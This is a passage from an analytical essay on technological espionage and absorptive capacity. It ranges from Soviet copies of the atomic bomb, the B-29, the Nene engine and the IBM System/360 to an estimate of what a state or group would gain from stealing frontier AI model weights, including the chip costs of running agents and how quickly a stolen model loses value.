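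The second Soviet test, in September 1951, offers some evidence about that effort. The implosion bomb yielded 38 kilotons, compared with 22 for the first, and included some of the improvements Beria had blocked. Soviet designers therefore had ideas for improving on the American design before they had finished copying it. But they had spent years learning from that design, so they might not have built a bomb by 1951 without the spies. The timing of the second test also depended on more than the design, because the rush to build the first bomb had left an inefficient and hazardous production system that took a great deal of effort to fix.

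### Estimates of the years saved

In the best-known estimate, Holloway thinks the Soviet Union could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence, which implies the intelligence saved two to three years. Gordon Dean, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, estimated in November 1950 that Fuchs had sped up the Soviet bomb by only one to two years, according to the news report *Great Help Given Russia by British Spy* (1950).

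Other historians doubt that the time saved can be quantified. Wellerstein (2015), in *Why spy?*, argues that this is hard because Soviet scientists repeated the work themselves and because making fissile material was most of the job. The historian Michael Gordin goes further, suggesting that checking the designs may have taken as much time as they saved. He accepts that the spies at least greatly reduced the Soviet Union's uncertainty, which, as the model shows, can save time on average.

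The estimates differ partly because Dean considered only the loss of Fuchs, whereas Holloway removed all intelligence about the American bomb. Without Fuchs, the Soviets would still have had Hall's description of implosion. Dean also made his estimate when the West knew almost nothing about the inside of the Soviet project. Holloway knew far more, but his figure is still a judgement rather than a calculation.

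The participants also had reputations to protect. In the early 1990s, veterans of Soviet intelligence claimed much of the credit for the bomb. In *The Khariton version*, Khariton and Smirnov rejected the idea that spies rather than physicists had produced it. Chernyshev, writing in a Russian journal for the 80th anniversary of the country's nuclear industry, considers intelligence paramount until 1945 and Soviet effort more important afterwards. He adds that an earlier start would hardly have helped, because there was no uranium. That argument is plausible for the German uranium, which the Soviet Union could not have reached before 1945, but less so for its own deposits in Central Asia, which it could have begun to develop sooner.

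Holloway's estimate of two to three years seems reasonable as an upper limit. The higher part of that range is right only if the spies sped up plutonium production as well as the design, and there is less evidence for that. A saving of one to two years fits the record at least as well. A saving of zero would be surprising, because checking a working design is usually quicker than inventing one.

### Britain had the people

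Britain is a useful comparison because it had legitimate access to much of what the Soviet Union stole. Its scientists had worked at Los Alamos, and several had helped design the plutonium bomb. The United States ended official cooperation in 1946. The British government decided to build its own bomb in January 1947 and tested one, also a plutonium implosion design, in October 1952. According to Chernyshev, Henry Tizard, a senior British defence scientist, remarked that Britain "knew everything in 1945" but finished in 1952.

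"Everything" is an exaggeration, since British scientists had seen little of the American plutonium reactors. That gap in their knowledge fits the two-track model well. Britain had people who understood the design but still had to build reactors and a plant to extract plutonium. Its first production reactor did not start until October 1950, more than two years after the Soviet one.

The Soviet Union's earlier start and greater resources could help explain why it finished three years before Britain, so the comparison does not show that stolen documents were worth more than experienced people. Stalin started 17 months before the British government and told Kurchatov to ask for whatever he liked, while Britain had much less money and labour to spare. The comparison also does not cleanly separate documents from people, because British scientists brought home notes as well as experience, and the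 Soviet Union had strong physicists of its own to interpret the documents. Fuchs worked for both programmes, since he joined Britain's atomic research centre after the war and kept passing information to Moscow.

The British case shows that experienced designers could not make up for missing plutonium. But we cannot tell from this case how long the British would have taken without those designers, so we cannot tell how much time their tacit knowledge, the skill that documents do not convey, saved.

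### Why a year or two may have mattered

In his foreword to Shamberg's *The Soviet Atomic Bomb* (2001), the economist and Air Force colonel Raymond Franck writes that the United States had planned to contain Soviet expansion for perhaps 15 years and expected to have a nuclear monopoly for most of that time. The Soviet test in 1949 came at least five years too early for this plan. Together with the communist victory in China and the invasion of South Korea, it led Washington to extend containment to the whole world.

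The Korean War is the strongest reason to think that saving a little time mattered. Stalin had refused to support a North Korean invasion of the South because he feared American intervention. He agreed in 1950, according to some accounts partly because he thought Soviet nuclear weapons would keep the Americans out. The invasion began ten months after the first Soviet test, so a one-year delay would have left Stalin without a tested bomb when he made his decision.

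It is uncertain how much the bomb influenced Stalin. He had taken a hard line over Berlin in 1948, before he had a bomb, and Holloway doubts that the test made him feel secure. At the end of 1949 the Soviet Union had produced 19 kilograms of plutonium, enough for about three bombs of the first design, while the United States had 235 nuclear weapons. The United States did intervene in Korea, and it responded to the test by starting large-scale work on the hydrogen bomb in January 1950. If the owner of a stolen design notices the thief's progress and speeds up its own work, the thief's advantage can shrink.

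Some AI governance researchers worry that espionage is dangerous even if the thief gains little and never overtakes the owner. A leading AI developer with only a short lead may feel unable to spend time on safety, and discovering a theft could make rivals more hostile and less willing to cooperate.

### From bomb designs to model weights

Another argument drawn from the atomic spies is that espionage will matter less if AI progress depends mainly on training larger models with more data and computing power, because a spy cannot steal a data centre. Espionage could be decisive if progress depends instead on a few ideas that only the leader has, since a spy can write these down, as Fuchs did with implosion.

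The two-track model also applies to algorithmic insights. Suppose a country needs six months to work out the methods for a frontier model and two years to obtain enough chips and train it. Stealing the methods would save no time, because the chips and training take longer. The main exception is a method that makes training more efficient. One that halved the computing power required could shorten the longer track considerably, much as better production methods could shorten the wait for plutonium.

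Weights are different because the computing needed to produce them has already been done. In the same example, a country that steals them gets the model up to two years early, minus the time it takes to get it running. If training at the necessary scale took three years, the theft would save up to three. The argument therefore reverses for weights, because the more a model's capability depends on scale, the more time a thief can save by stealing them.

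In this respect, stealing weights is closer to stealing plutonium than to stealing a bomb design, but a thief can copy weights without limit, while each new bomb needs more plutonium. A thief should also be able to check stolen weights faster. Soviet scientists spent years checking that the American design would work, whereas someone with the right hardware can run a stolen model and test it within days. Hidden flaws might take longer to find.

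The Soviet bomb project left the country with mines, reactors and designers who could improve on the stolen design. A thief with only a model's weights has skipped the work that would have built the equivalent capacity. Unless it can train a successor itself, it will have to steal again when the owner releases a better model.

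## Absorptive capacity: why some copies worked and others did not

Absorptive capacity is the ability of an organisation or country to recognise, assimilate and use outside knowledge. According to *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019), the spy ring of John Walker, a US Navy communications specialist, helped the Soviet Union learn how the Navy made its quiet submarine propellers. But for a time the Soviet Union could not use this knowledge, because its milling machines could not cut metal accurately enough.

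In late 1983 and early 1984 the Japanese company Toshiba Machine illegally sold the Soviet Union several high-precision milling machines, with controls from the Norwegian company Kongsberg. The National Academies reported in 1991 that Soviet factories used the machines to mass-produce quiet propellers, which made Soviet submarines much harder to track. The machines were probably not the only cause, because Soviet submarines had started to become quieter in the 1970s.

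### Prior knowledge and tacit knowledge

The term comes from *Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990), which argues that a company's ability to use outside knowledge depends largely on what it already knows about the subject. The paper cites an experiment in which students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned another language, LISP, much more effectively than those who didn't, partly because they understood the concepts behind the commands. Companies gain this kind of background through their own research and manufacturing, or by training their staff.

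Research therefore both produces new knowledge and helps a company understand what others have discovered. A company that stops doing research in a fast-moving field saves money at first but gradually loses the ability to learn from others. Cohen and Levinthal call the extreme case "lockout", in which the company no longer recognises important developments and catching up costs so much that it may not be worth trying. A country that steals technology instead of doing research could face the same problem.

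Hiring experts is only a partial solution because much of what they need to know is specific to their new employer, such as how its equipment behaves and who can solve which problem. One well-informed person can interpret outside information for everyone else, as Kurchatov did in the Soviet bomb project, but the others still need enough background to understand what they are told.

Some of this background is tacit knowledge, which people gain by doing the work and pass on in person. The chemist Michael Polanyi, who developed the idea, wrote that "we can know more than we can tell". Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* gives the example of the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator. Its inventors at Berkeley published many papers about it, but other laboratories often could not build one without a former Berkeley student.

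Absorptive capacity belongs to the receiver, while both the receiver and the original maker have tacit knowledge. Stolen documents leave out most of the maker's tacit knowledge, so the thief's engineers have to reconstruct it using their own skills.

Both differ from money, materials and political will. Money can buy a furnace, and a government can give a project first claim on scarce metals, but engineers still need time to learn how to cast a part without cracks. Money and political will can shorten that time by allowing more experiments at once, but they seldom remove the need for them.

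A task can also come to require less skill. Dennis describes how the first laboratories to use the polymerase chain reaction, a method of copying DNA, depended on a technician with "golden hands". Manufacturers later built the procedure into machines that anyone with some training could use.

### The skills of bomb designers

In a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argue that nuclear weapons design depends heavily on tacit knowledge, an argument they first published as an article in 1995. They point out that the founders of Los Alamos badly underestimated the work. The first plan, from autumn 1942, had room for 43 people, including secretaries. Less than three years later, the laboratory had about 3,000 technical staff, many of them working on practical problems such as how to mould explosives without cracks or bubbles.

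MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of nuclear weapons laboratories. By the 1980s the designers had some of the world's most powerful computers, but they still considered a prediction "pretty good" if the actual explosive yield was within 25 percent of it. They relied on judgement learned from experienced colleagues and nuclear tests. Dennis estimates that training such a designer took about ten years, and that the United States had only 50 of them even at the height of the Cold War.

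The third part of the argument is that later nuclear programmes all seem to have taken longer than the Manhattan Project, even those that had a design to copy. British scientists could list the components of the American bomb, but none of them knew how to make a crucible that molten plutonium would not damage. Their explosive blocks shrank unevenly in the moulds, and the scientists filled the gaps with adhesive tape. In 1944 British planners expected their atomic research centre to need fewer than 400 staff. By 1952 the programme had more than 5,000, not counting industrial workers.

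A long programme is weak evidence that a country lacked skills, however, because the Soviet and British bombs also had to wait for plutonium. Pakistan is a better test. According to press reports that Dennis cites, China gave Pakistan bomb blueprints and enough enriched uranium for two bombs in 1982. American officials said that Pakistani engineers still took several years to master implosion. If both accounts are accurate, Pakistan had the design and the material, so a lack of skill is the most likely reason for the delay.

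The main objection is that the first nuclear test by each country after the United States seems to have succeeded. If documents leave out so much, some of these tests should have failed. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge the problem, but point out that the first two tests by Livermore, the second American weapons laboratory, failed in 1953 even though the United States already had working bombs. But Livermore was trying a new kind of core, so its failures are poor evidence about copying. North Korea's first test, in 2006, is a more relevant exception, since it yielded less than a kiloton and was probably a partial failure.

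The record fits Dennis's more modest conclusion that a lack of tacit knowledge slows a weapons program rather than stopping it. Most countries found their mistakes during years of experiments before their first nuclear test. They could also draw on related skills from civilian nuclear power and conventional explosives, as MacKenzie and Spinardi concede.

### Copying a bomber and a jet engine

In 1944 three American B-29 bombers made emergency landings in the Soviet Far East after raids on Japanese targets. The Soviet Union, then neutral in the war with Japan, interned the aircraft. It had no comparable bomber, and in 1945 Stalin ordered the designer Andrei Tupolev to copy the B-29 as closely as possible. Tupolev's team took one aircraft apart to measure every component, used another for test flights and kept the third for reference. The copy, the Tu-4, first flew in May 1947, and Soviet factories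 had built more than 800 by 1952.

Although the team had complete working aircraft, it could not simply reproduce the parts. American manufacturers made sheet metal in fractions of an inch, while Soviet mills used millimetres. A sheet one-sixteenth of an inch thick measures 1.5875 millimetres. If the nearest Soviet sizes were 1.5 and 1.8 millimetres, the first would be about 6 percent thinner, and therefore weaker, and the second would be about 13 percent thicker and heavier. Engineers had to make choices like this throughout the aircraft and then check that it was still strong and light enough.

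Soviet industry also had to learn to make new aluminium alloys, pressurised cabins, radar and remote-controlled gun turrets. Hundreds of factories and research institutes took part. Tupolev used Soviet components where good alternatives already existed. The Tu-4 had Soviet guns and a Soviet engine developed from an American engine licensed in the 1930s.

The Tu-4 supports the idea that a copier needs absorptive capacity, but it also shows that a country can build some of that capacity during the project. Tupolev used the new materials and equipment in his later bombers. This was possible partly because Stalin gave the Tu-4 a priority few projects could have. The B-29 was also going out of date by then. In 1951, while Soviet factories were still building Tu-4s, MiG-15 jet fighters forced American B-29s over Korea to stop daylight bombing.

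The MiG-15 had a copied engine. In 1946 the British government allowed Rolls-Royce to sell the Soviet Union several dozen jet engines, including the Nene, one of the most powerful of its time. Soviet engineers therefore had working samples without spying.

The turbine blades were especially hard to copy. They spin in very hot gas under a heavy load, and Rolls-Royce made them from a special nickel alloy. Chemical analysis can identify the metals in a blade, but it does not fully show how the maker melted, forged and heat-treated them. Soviet metallurgists had to develop an equivalent alloy, and the first Soviet-built engines had short service lives. The copied engine still went into production in 1948, and an improved version soon produced more thrust than the original. Soviet teams were already designing their own jet engines and had copied German ones, so they had the kind of prior knowledge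 Cohen and Levinthal describe.

### Whether imitation has become harder

Gilli and Gilli argue that such successes were typical of an earlier period, because weapons have since become far more complex. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. If any two components could interfere, 300 components would have about 45,000 possible conflicts, and 300,000 would have about 45 billion. Most pairs never interact, so the real numbers are much smaller, but the calculation shows why putting an aircraft together has become harder than making its parts.

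Modern weapons also tolerate less error. Three screws that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can make a stealth aircraft visible to radar. The F-4 fighter of 1958 had about 1,000 lines of software. The F-35 of 2015 had 5.6 million, and a minor mistake in them could ground the aircraft.

Imitators have also lost the help they once had from civilian industry. In the early twentieth century, factories that made cars, bicycles and sewing machines used similar tools and methods, and car manufacturers could switch to aircraft engines. Rolls-Royce was delivering a reliable engine within a year of starting. Gilli and Gilli think today's weapons need such specialised tools and experience that a strong civilian economy is no longer enough. They contrast Imperial Germany, which quickly matched Britain's Dreadnought battleship, with China, which struggled to match the American F-22 stealth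 fighter despite extensive cyber espionage.

Political scientists have often objected that a determined government will find a way to copy what it needs. In *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can’t Steal Its Way* (Gady 2019), Mauro Gilli replied that China had been working on fighter engines since the 1980s and had spent more than $20 billion on them in the previous decade. Its most advanced engines still exploded in ground tests, and its engineers did not know why. This is good evidence that will and money cannot quickly replace experience. But China did not have to wait for those engines, because it could fly its J-20 stealth fighter with less advanced ones.

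Robert Farley raised a different objection, summarised in The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019). He argued that China was behind the United States in stealth technology but ahead of every other country. If so, China had gained a useful weapon without matching the best one.

The objection has become stronger since then. In 2024 China flew a second stealth fighter, the J-35, at an air show in Zhuhai. Wong, in *China's Copycat Fighter*, describes it as a cheaper competitor to the F-35. A display flight does not show how well an aircraft avoids radar, so Gilli and Gilli may still be right that China cannot equal American performance, but their argument gives less reason to think that China cannot come close.

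### Copying lag and product generations

How much a delay matters depends on how soon the owner replaces the product. Let c be the copying lag, which is the time between the appearance of an original and a working copy in regular production. Let g be the length of a product generation, which is the time until the owner introduces a better product. After t years the owner has introduced t/g generations. The copier has only those that the owner had introduced c years earlier, or (t − c)/g. On average, the copier is therefore behind by

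t/g − (t − c)/g = c/g generations.

The table shows this for a copier with a constant lag of four years.

| Length of a generation, g (years) | Generations behind, c/g | Share of the time the copier has the owner's latest product |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.25 | 75% |
| 8 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 4 | 1 | 0% |
| 2 | 2 | 0% |
| 1 | 4 | 0% |

The copier is no slower in the last row than in the first, but it has gone from usually having the latest product to being four generations behind. It would have to shorten its lag as fast as the owner shortens its generations to keep its position. The formula assumes that the copier reproduces every generation in turn. A copier could do better by skipping a generation, or by stealing a design before the owner finishes the product.

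Complexity can lengthen both c and g. The F-22 entered service in 2005 and the J-20 in 2017, so the lag was about 12 years if we count the J-20 as its counterpart. But the United States had not yet replaced its stealth fighters with a new generation, so China was less than one generation behind. Gilli and Gilli give evidence that copying now takes longer, but that does not by itself show that copiers fall further behind.

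Generations were much shorter in electronics. In the 1980s the capacity of the leading memory chips quadrupled about every three years. Gorbachev's adviser Roald Sagdeev estimated that the Soviet Union was 15 years behind in electronics, which would be five generations of memory chips, or a roughly thousandfold difference in capacity. This is only an illustration, since Sagdeev was estimating the lag in Soviet electronics as a whole, not the time it took to copy a chip.

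### Soviet copies of the IBM System/360

IBM announced the System/360, a family of compatible computers, in April 1964. In the late 1960s the Soviet Union and its East European allies decided to build their own family, the ES computers, with the same architecture. The first models appeared in the early 1970s, after IBM had announced its next generation, the System/370, in June 1970. The ES computers came seven or eight years after the System/360, and a generation lasted about six years, so the ES programme started a little more than one generation behind.

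The engineers of the ES machines designed their own circuits to carry out the same instructions as IBM's, so that the computers could run IBM software. IBM had published manuals describing those instructions, so much of the necessary information was available without espionage. Manufacturing was harder, and Soviet-bloc factories had particular trouble making reliable disk drives and other equipment.

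Critics of the Soviet decision to copy IBM argue that it ended better domestic designs. Their main example is the BESM-6, which Sergei Lebedev's institute completed in the second half of the 1960s and which could carry out about a million operations a second. Lebedev opposed the decision. Other Soviet specialists wanted to work with the British company ICL, which might have given them access to experienced designers as well as a design.

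Supporters of the decision argue that the Soviet Union had too many incompatible computers and too little software for any of them. Compatibility with IBM gave it access to many existing programs, which would have taken Soviet programmers years to write. Some domestic work also continued alongside the copying. Soviet factories made the BESM-6 into the 1980s, and Lebedev's institute went on to design the Elbrus computers.

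The critics are probably right that copying did some harm, because engineers who spend years reproducing IBM's decisions get less practice making their own, which is how lockout would begin. But the factories that struggled to make parts for the ES computers would also have struggled to make parts for better Soviet designs. Copying may have made the Soviet lag harder to close, but poor manufacturing seems a more important cause of it.

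### East Germany's one-megabit chip

In September 1988 the East German leader, Erich Honecker, received a sample of his country's first one-megabit memory chip. The government was spending billions of marks on microelectronics. The Stasi had provided stolen Western designs and documents, and buyers had evaded the embargo to obtain manufacturing equipment. Japanese companies had been mass-producing one-megabit chips for about two years by then. East Germany had still made only small quantities when the state collapsed.

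Engineers may manage to make one working sample of a chip, but a factory has to make thousands cheaply. Factories make chips in batches on thin discs of silicon, and dust or slight misalignment can ruin many of them. Suppose it costs 10,000 marks to process a disc with 100 chips on it. If they all work, each costs 100 marks, but if only ten work, each working chip costs 1,000. Engineers raise the share of working chips through long practice with the same machines and materials. An East German factory with smuggled equipment could not easily ask the manufacturer to install it, repair it or train the staff.

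Even if East Germany had started volume production in 1990, it would have been four years behind Japan, or about 1.3 generations if a generation lasted three years.

In *Does Effective Espionage Lead to Success in Science and Technology?* (2004), the historian Kristie Macrakis concludes that the Stasi's technical espionage largely failed to bring East Germany such success. The Stasi was very good at obtaining what industry wanted, but East German computing and microelectronics stayed behind the West's. This was partly because a country that concentrates on copying is always following someone else, and partly because secrecy and tight security restricted the outside contacts that scientists need.

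This is compatible with Glitz and Meyersson's results, since espionage can narrow a gap without closing it. They found the largest gains in sectors already close to the West German level. Microelectronics was a harder case because East Germany started far behind in a field that was advancing very fast.

### Spreading technology through an economy

Even a successful copy may benefit only one factory. In 1969 the CIA concluded that no major branch of Soviet industry used technology as advanced, on average, as that of the United States or Western Europe, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Explaining China's Diffusion Deficit* (2024). The average matters because a country can have excellent machines in a few favoured plants while most of its industry uses old ones.

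The National Academies panel found the same weakness in 1991. Soviet industry had long struggled to apply and spread foreign technology, and the disruption caused by Gorbachev's reforms seemed to be making this worse. But the Soviet Union was still good at obtaining one or a few copies of an item. Some of these copies removed a bottleneck, as the Toshiba machines did, and others may have reassured Soviet designers that an approach had worked in the West.

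The panel reported that the United States was ahead in 15 of 20 military technologies in 1990, up from 13 of 20 in 1986. The two lists differ, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that the American lead grew. The later list omits nuclear warheads, in which the countries had been equal, and divides materials into two categories. One apparent American gain was in power sources, a category whose definition had also changed. Both lists show a large American lead, including in computers and microelectronics. By 1990 the Soviet Union was ahead only in conventional warheads and armour materials.

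Incentives help explain why technology spread slowly. Soviet managers earned bonuses mainly for meeting output targets. A manager who stopped production to install a new process might miss the target and would gain little if the product improved. Weapons factories were under more pressure to improve because military inspectors could reject poor work, and the leadership also gave these factories better supplies. These differences may be one reason Soviet weapons were closer to Western standards than most other Soviet products.

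The Diplomat's *Why China’s Technology Theft Poses a Bigger Challenge* argues that China can use stolen technology better than the Soviet Union could, because its economy is more dynamic and has far more contact with the rest of the world. Chinese companies are part of international supply chains, and Chinese students and researchers work in foreign universities. These contacts probably help them gain tacit knowledge that documents leave out. The Foreign Policy Research Institute is more sceptical, arguing that China, like the Soviet Union in the 1960s, is weak at spreading new technology through its economy.

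### What decided whether a copy was useful

Five conditions account for most of the differences between these cases. A government could make up for a weakness in one condition by giving a project exceptional priority, as Stalin did with the Tu-4, but it could not do this for every factory at once.

- Closeness to the frontier: the receiver's engineers had already worked on something similar, as Soviet jet-engine designers had before they bought the Nene.
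- Precision manufacturing: factories could make the parts accurately and repeatedly, which East Germany never managed with its one-megabit chip.
- Materials: the receiver could obtain or develop the necessary alloys and chemicals, and knew how to process them.
- Skilled people: the receiver had engineers who could solve the problems that the documents left out, or could learn from people who had already solved them.
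- Incentives: the managers who had to adopt the technology would benefit from doing so, and would not lose a bonus because production stopped.

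## What a thief needs in order to use stolen weights

Soviet engineers who received a stolen design still had to build what it described. People who think stolen weights would be decisive often argue that weights are different because they work at once. The argument depends on four premises:

- The file is the product itself and not a description of it.
- Anything else the thief needs to run the model is public or easy to rebuild.
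- The thief has enough chips.
- Running the model matters more to the thief than building the next one.

### The file and the software around it

The weights are the trained model, so an exact copy gives answers as good as the owner's. The thief's engineers do not need to understand how the owner trained the model, so absorptive capacity matters much less than it did for a jet engine.

To run a model, a thief needs software as well as the weights. An inference engine loads the weights and does the calculations in the right order. A tokenizer, usually a separate file, converts text into tokens and back. If the model works as an agent, carrying out long tasks by itself, other software gives it tools such as a web browser and keeps a record of what it has done.

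Much of this software is public, including free inference engines that run most open-weight models and free software for agents. Private versions also leak. In *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*, testimony to a commission that advises the US Congress, Lohn (2026) assumes that Chinese developers combed through the source code that leaked from Anthropic in spring 2026.

A secret model may still be harder to run than an open one. Weights files usually give a name and dimensions for each block of numbers, which show how many layers the network has and how wide they are. The files may not show which formula a layer applies to its inputs or how the model keeps track of word order. The thief's engineers can try different possibilities, and they would find many of their mistakes quickly because a wrong guess often produces gibberish.

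Hardware could cause a longer delay. The owner may have compressed the weights in a private format, or written its inference engine for chips that the thief doesn't have, such as Google's TPUs. The thief would then have to rewrite the software for other chips and make it fast enough to be worth using. A competent team might get correct output from the model within days or weeks but need months to run it efficiently. Stealing the inference code along with the weights would save much of that time. These estimates are guesses, because in the best-known public cases the developer had helped outsiders use the model.

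### What outsiders did with LLaMA and Kimi K3

In February 2023 Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models with 7 billion to 65 billion parameters, the individual numbers that make up the weights. Meta gave the weights only to researchers who applied. On 3 March someone on the internet forum 4chan posted a link to a copy.

Outsiders were using the LLaMA models almost immediately. A week after the leak, the programmer Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, free software that could run the smallest model on a laptop. Three days later, researchers at Stanford University presented Alpaca, a version of the same model trained to follow instructions. They had spent less than $600, mostly on 52,000 example answers from an OpenAI model.

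Training such a model from scratch was much harder. Meta had used 2,048 chips for about three weeks to train the largest LLaMA model, which had 65 billion parameters. By June 2023 a project called OpenLLaMA had trained its own versions, but only up to 13 billion parameters. It relied on Meta's paper describing the architecture and the sources of the training data. The leaked weights let people run and adapt LLaMA, but the paper was more useful for building a replacement.

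The LLaMA leak is good evidence that leaked weights can be used quickly, but it does little to show that they give a thief a decisive advantage. Even the largest LLaMA model was small enough to run on a few chips, and Meta had published code for running it. The model was also behind the frontier within days of the leak, because OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March.

In a more recent case, the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July. *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model* (Lv, 2026) gives its size as 2.8 trillion parameters, more than 40 times that of the largest LLaMA model. Fortune (2026) described it as the largest open-weight language model available. It scored just behind the best American models of that month on many benchmarks.

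A developer can do a lot to help outsiders use its model, as Moonshot AI did with K3. Before the release, Moonshot's *Kimi K3* (2026), a page on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, gave the release date and described the model's architecture as new. Moonshot then published a detailed technical report and three pieces of its training infrastructure with the weights. The research firm SemiAnalysis includes K3 on its dashboard comparing how well different hardware runs models.

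Someone who had stolen K3 without those documents would have had more to work out. The network contains 896 groups of units, known as experts, and activates only 16 of them for each token. The thief would have had to reproduce the rule that chooses the experts, along with the other new parts of the architecture. This would have been a serious engineering task, but a thief with the whole file could have tested each attempt by running the model to see whether it worked.

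Even with Moonshot's help, a recipient could not easily rebuild K3. The items Lv lists do not include the training data, and a recipient would also need the chips for a training run as large as K3's.

### Chips for one copy and for a million agents

A model can answer quickly only if its weights are in the fast memory attached to the chips. At one byte per parameter, a model with a trillion parameters takes up about 1,000 gigabytes. Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, and companies usually install eight of them in a server:

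8 × 141 = 1,128 gigabytes.

One copy therefore fits on a single server, with 128 gigabytes left for the text that the model is working on.

The largest models now need somewhat more. K3 would take up 2,800 gigabytes at one byte per parameter, but eight of Nvidia's newer B300 chips, with 288 gigabytes each, hold only 2,304. Compressing K3 to half a byte per parameter, which is common but can reduce accuracy slightly, shrinks it to 1,400 gigabytes, so it fits easily. Activating only a few experts at a time reduces the calculation but not the memory required, because the next token may use different experts.

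One server is cheap by the standards of a state. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* puts the capital cost of a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia at $6.4 billion for computing capacity equal to about 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or roughly $79,000 per H100-equivalent. The H200 does calculations at about the same speed as the H100, so at that rate a server with eight H200s would cost around $630,000, which a criminal group could also afford.

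A large workforce of agents costs far more. The number of chips it needs is

chips = N × r / s,

where N is the number of agents, r is the number of tokens that each agent produces per second, and s is the number of tokens that each chip produces per second for all the agents sharing it. In 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek reported about 1,850 output tokens per second per Nvidia chip for a model with 671 billion parameters. Huawei reported 1,943 for the same model on its own chips. With s at 1,900 and each agent producing 20 tokens a second, a million agents need about 10,500 chips.

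That figure is probably too low for agents doing long tasks. DeepSeek's figure came from a service in which the average conversation was about 5,000 tokens long, and an agent may need to keep much more in memory. If each agent needs 5 gigabytes, the 128 gigabytes left on an H200 server would be enough for 25 agents, so a million agents would need 40,000 servers, or 320,000 chips.

An operator can run more agents per chip by spreading one copy of the weights over more chips. A group of 64 chips has 9,024 gigabytes of memory. Loading the weights leaves about 8,000 gigabytes, enough for 1,600 agents. A million agents then need 625 groups, or 40,000 chips.

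| How the operator runs a million agents | Agents per chip | Chips | Cost at $79,000 per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short conversations, where speed is the limit | 95 | 10,500 | $0.8 billion |
| Long tasks, one copy of the weights per 64 chips | 25 | 40,000 | $3.2 billion |
| Long tasks, one copy of the weights per 8 chips | 3 | 320,000 | $25 billion |

These figures show only the rough scale. They leave out the chips that process each agent's instructions and documents, and 20 tokens a second is slow for an agent. But equipment has improved since 2025. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that the world's capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of computing capacity now supports about 1.8 times as many agents.

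China has enough chips to run a million agents. In the middle row of the table, the Horinger data centre alone could run about two million, if Huawei used it for nothing else. A small state or a criminal group could run a few copies but not a million agents.

But the model's owner could run many more agents. Epoch AI estimates that Horinger has only 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Fast memory is especially scarce in China. Epoch AI puts Huawei's usable supply in 2026 at about one seventy-third of Nvidia's, although it expects this to rise to one eleventh by 2028. Chinese companies also have Western chips, some of them smuggled, so they can use more chips than Huawei makes.

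Converting a stolen model to run on Chinese chips could also take extra work. In an analysis of China's computing capacity, Epoch AI describes the software for those chips as unstable, poorly documented and prone to bugs. Huawei's result with DeepSeek's model shows that skilled engineers can still get good performance from the chips, at least for a model whose architecture they know.

A state that already runs its own models would gain better agents from the theft, but not more of them, because its chips are already running agents. If the stolen model needed more memory or calculation per token, the state could run fewer. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) makes the related argument that, in competition between the United States and China, total computing capacity will matter more than whether the best Chinese model equals the best American one. That is persuasive for uses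 that need many agents at once, but less so for uses in which one very capable agent can do something that a thousand weaker ones cannot.

Cyberattacks are one such use. Lohn told the commission that leading models were starting to give their users a tactical advantage in cybersecurity, and XBow's AI system had found more software flaws than any human on a leaderboard for finding them. An attacker who needs a few serious flaws in a rival's software might find them within weeks by running a few hundred agents. For this purpose, running the model matters more than building the next one. A state that wants a lasting technological lead would also need a successor to the stolen model, because the owner would soon have one.

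### How quickly a stolen model loses its value

New frontier models appear much more often than new fighter aircraft. Epoch AI lists the models that set successive records on its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. OpenAI's o1-mini set a record in September 2024, and three more models had each set a new one by mid-April 2025, an average of one every 72 days. The pace was still fast in 2026. In July, K3 ranked just behind GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, and by mid-November GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were at the top of the index.

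A model still has uses after a better one appears, because each improvement may be small. The record on the index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. A six-month-old model is therefore about 7 points behind, slightly more than the 6 points between o1-mini and its successor, o1.

The value of a stolen model depends on how much better it is than the best model the thief could otherwise use. Lohn estimates that Chinese models have tended to be about half a year behind the American leaders. If so, a Chinese company that stole the best American model would have its own equally good model in about six months. A group with less money might benefit for longer, but probably not much longer. In a review of its 2025 findings, Epoch AI reported that the best open-weight models that could run on a single consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the frontier. After K3 was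 released, nobody had much reason to steal a model weaker than K3.

These estimates compare models the public can use. Developers also have unreleased models, and a thief who stole one could gain more than six months.

The falling price of AI also reduces the value of a stolen model. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, a summary of research at Epoch AI, found that the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks had fallen about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 percent on a set of difficult science questions for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question.

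If the cost falls at a steady rate of 13-fold a year, the cost after t years is the original cost divided by 13^t. It falls by a factor of 3.6 in six months and 169 in two years. The actual decline is fastest at the beginning. Roodman and Bye found that the cost of reaching a new level of performance fell by 66 percent per quarter at first, equivalent to 75-fold a year, and by 32 percent per quarter two years later.

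This makes the alternatives cheaper without making the stolen model more expensive to run. Suppose a stolen model costs $13 to run on a certain job, and a year later a new model can do the same job for $1. A thief selling access to the stolen model would have to match that price and lose money on every job. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, uses similar reasoning to argue that open-weight models threaten frontier developers less than they appear to, since new frontier models are both more capable and cheaper to run at any given level of performance.

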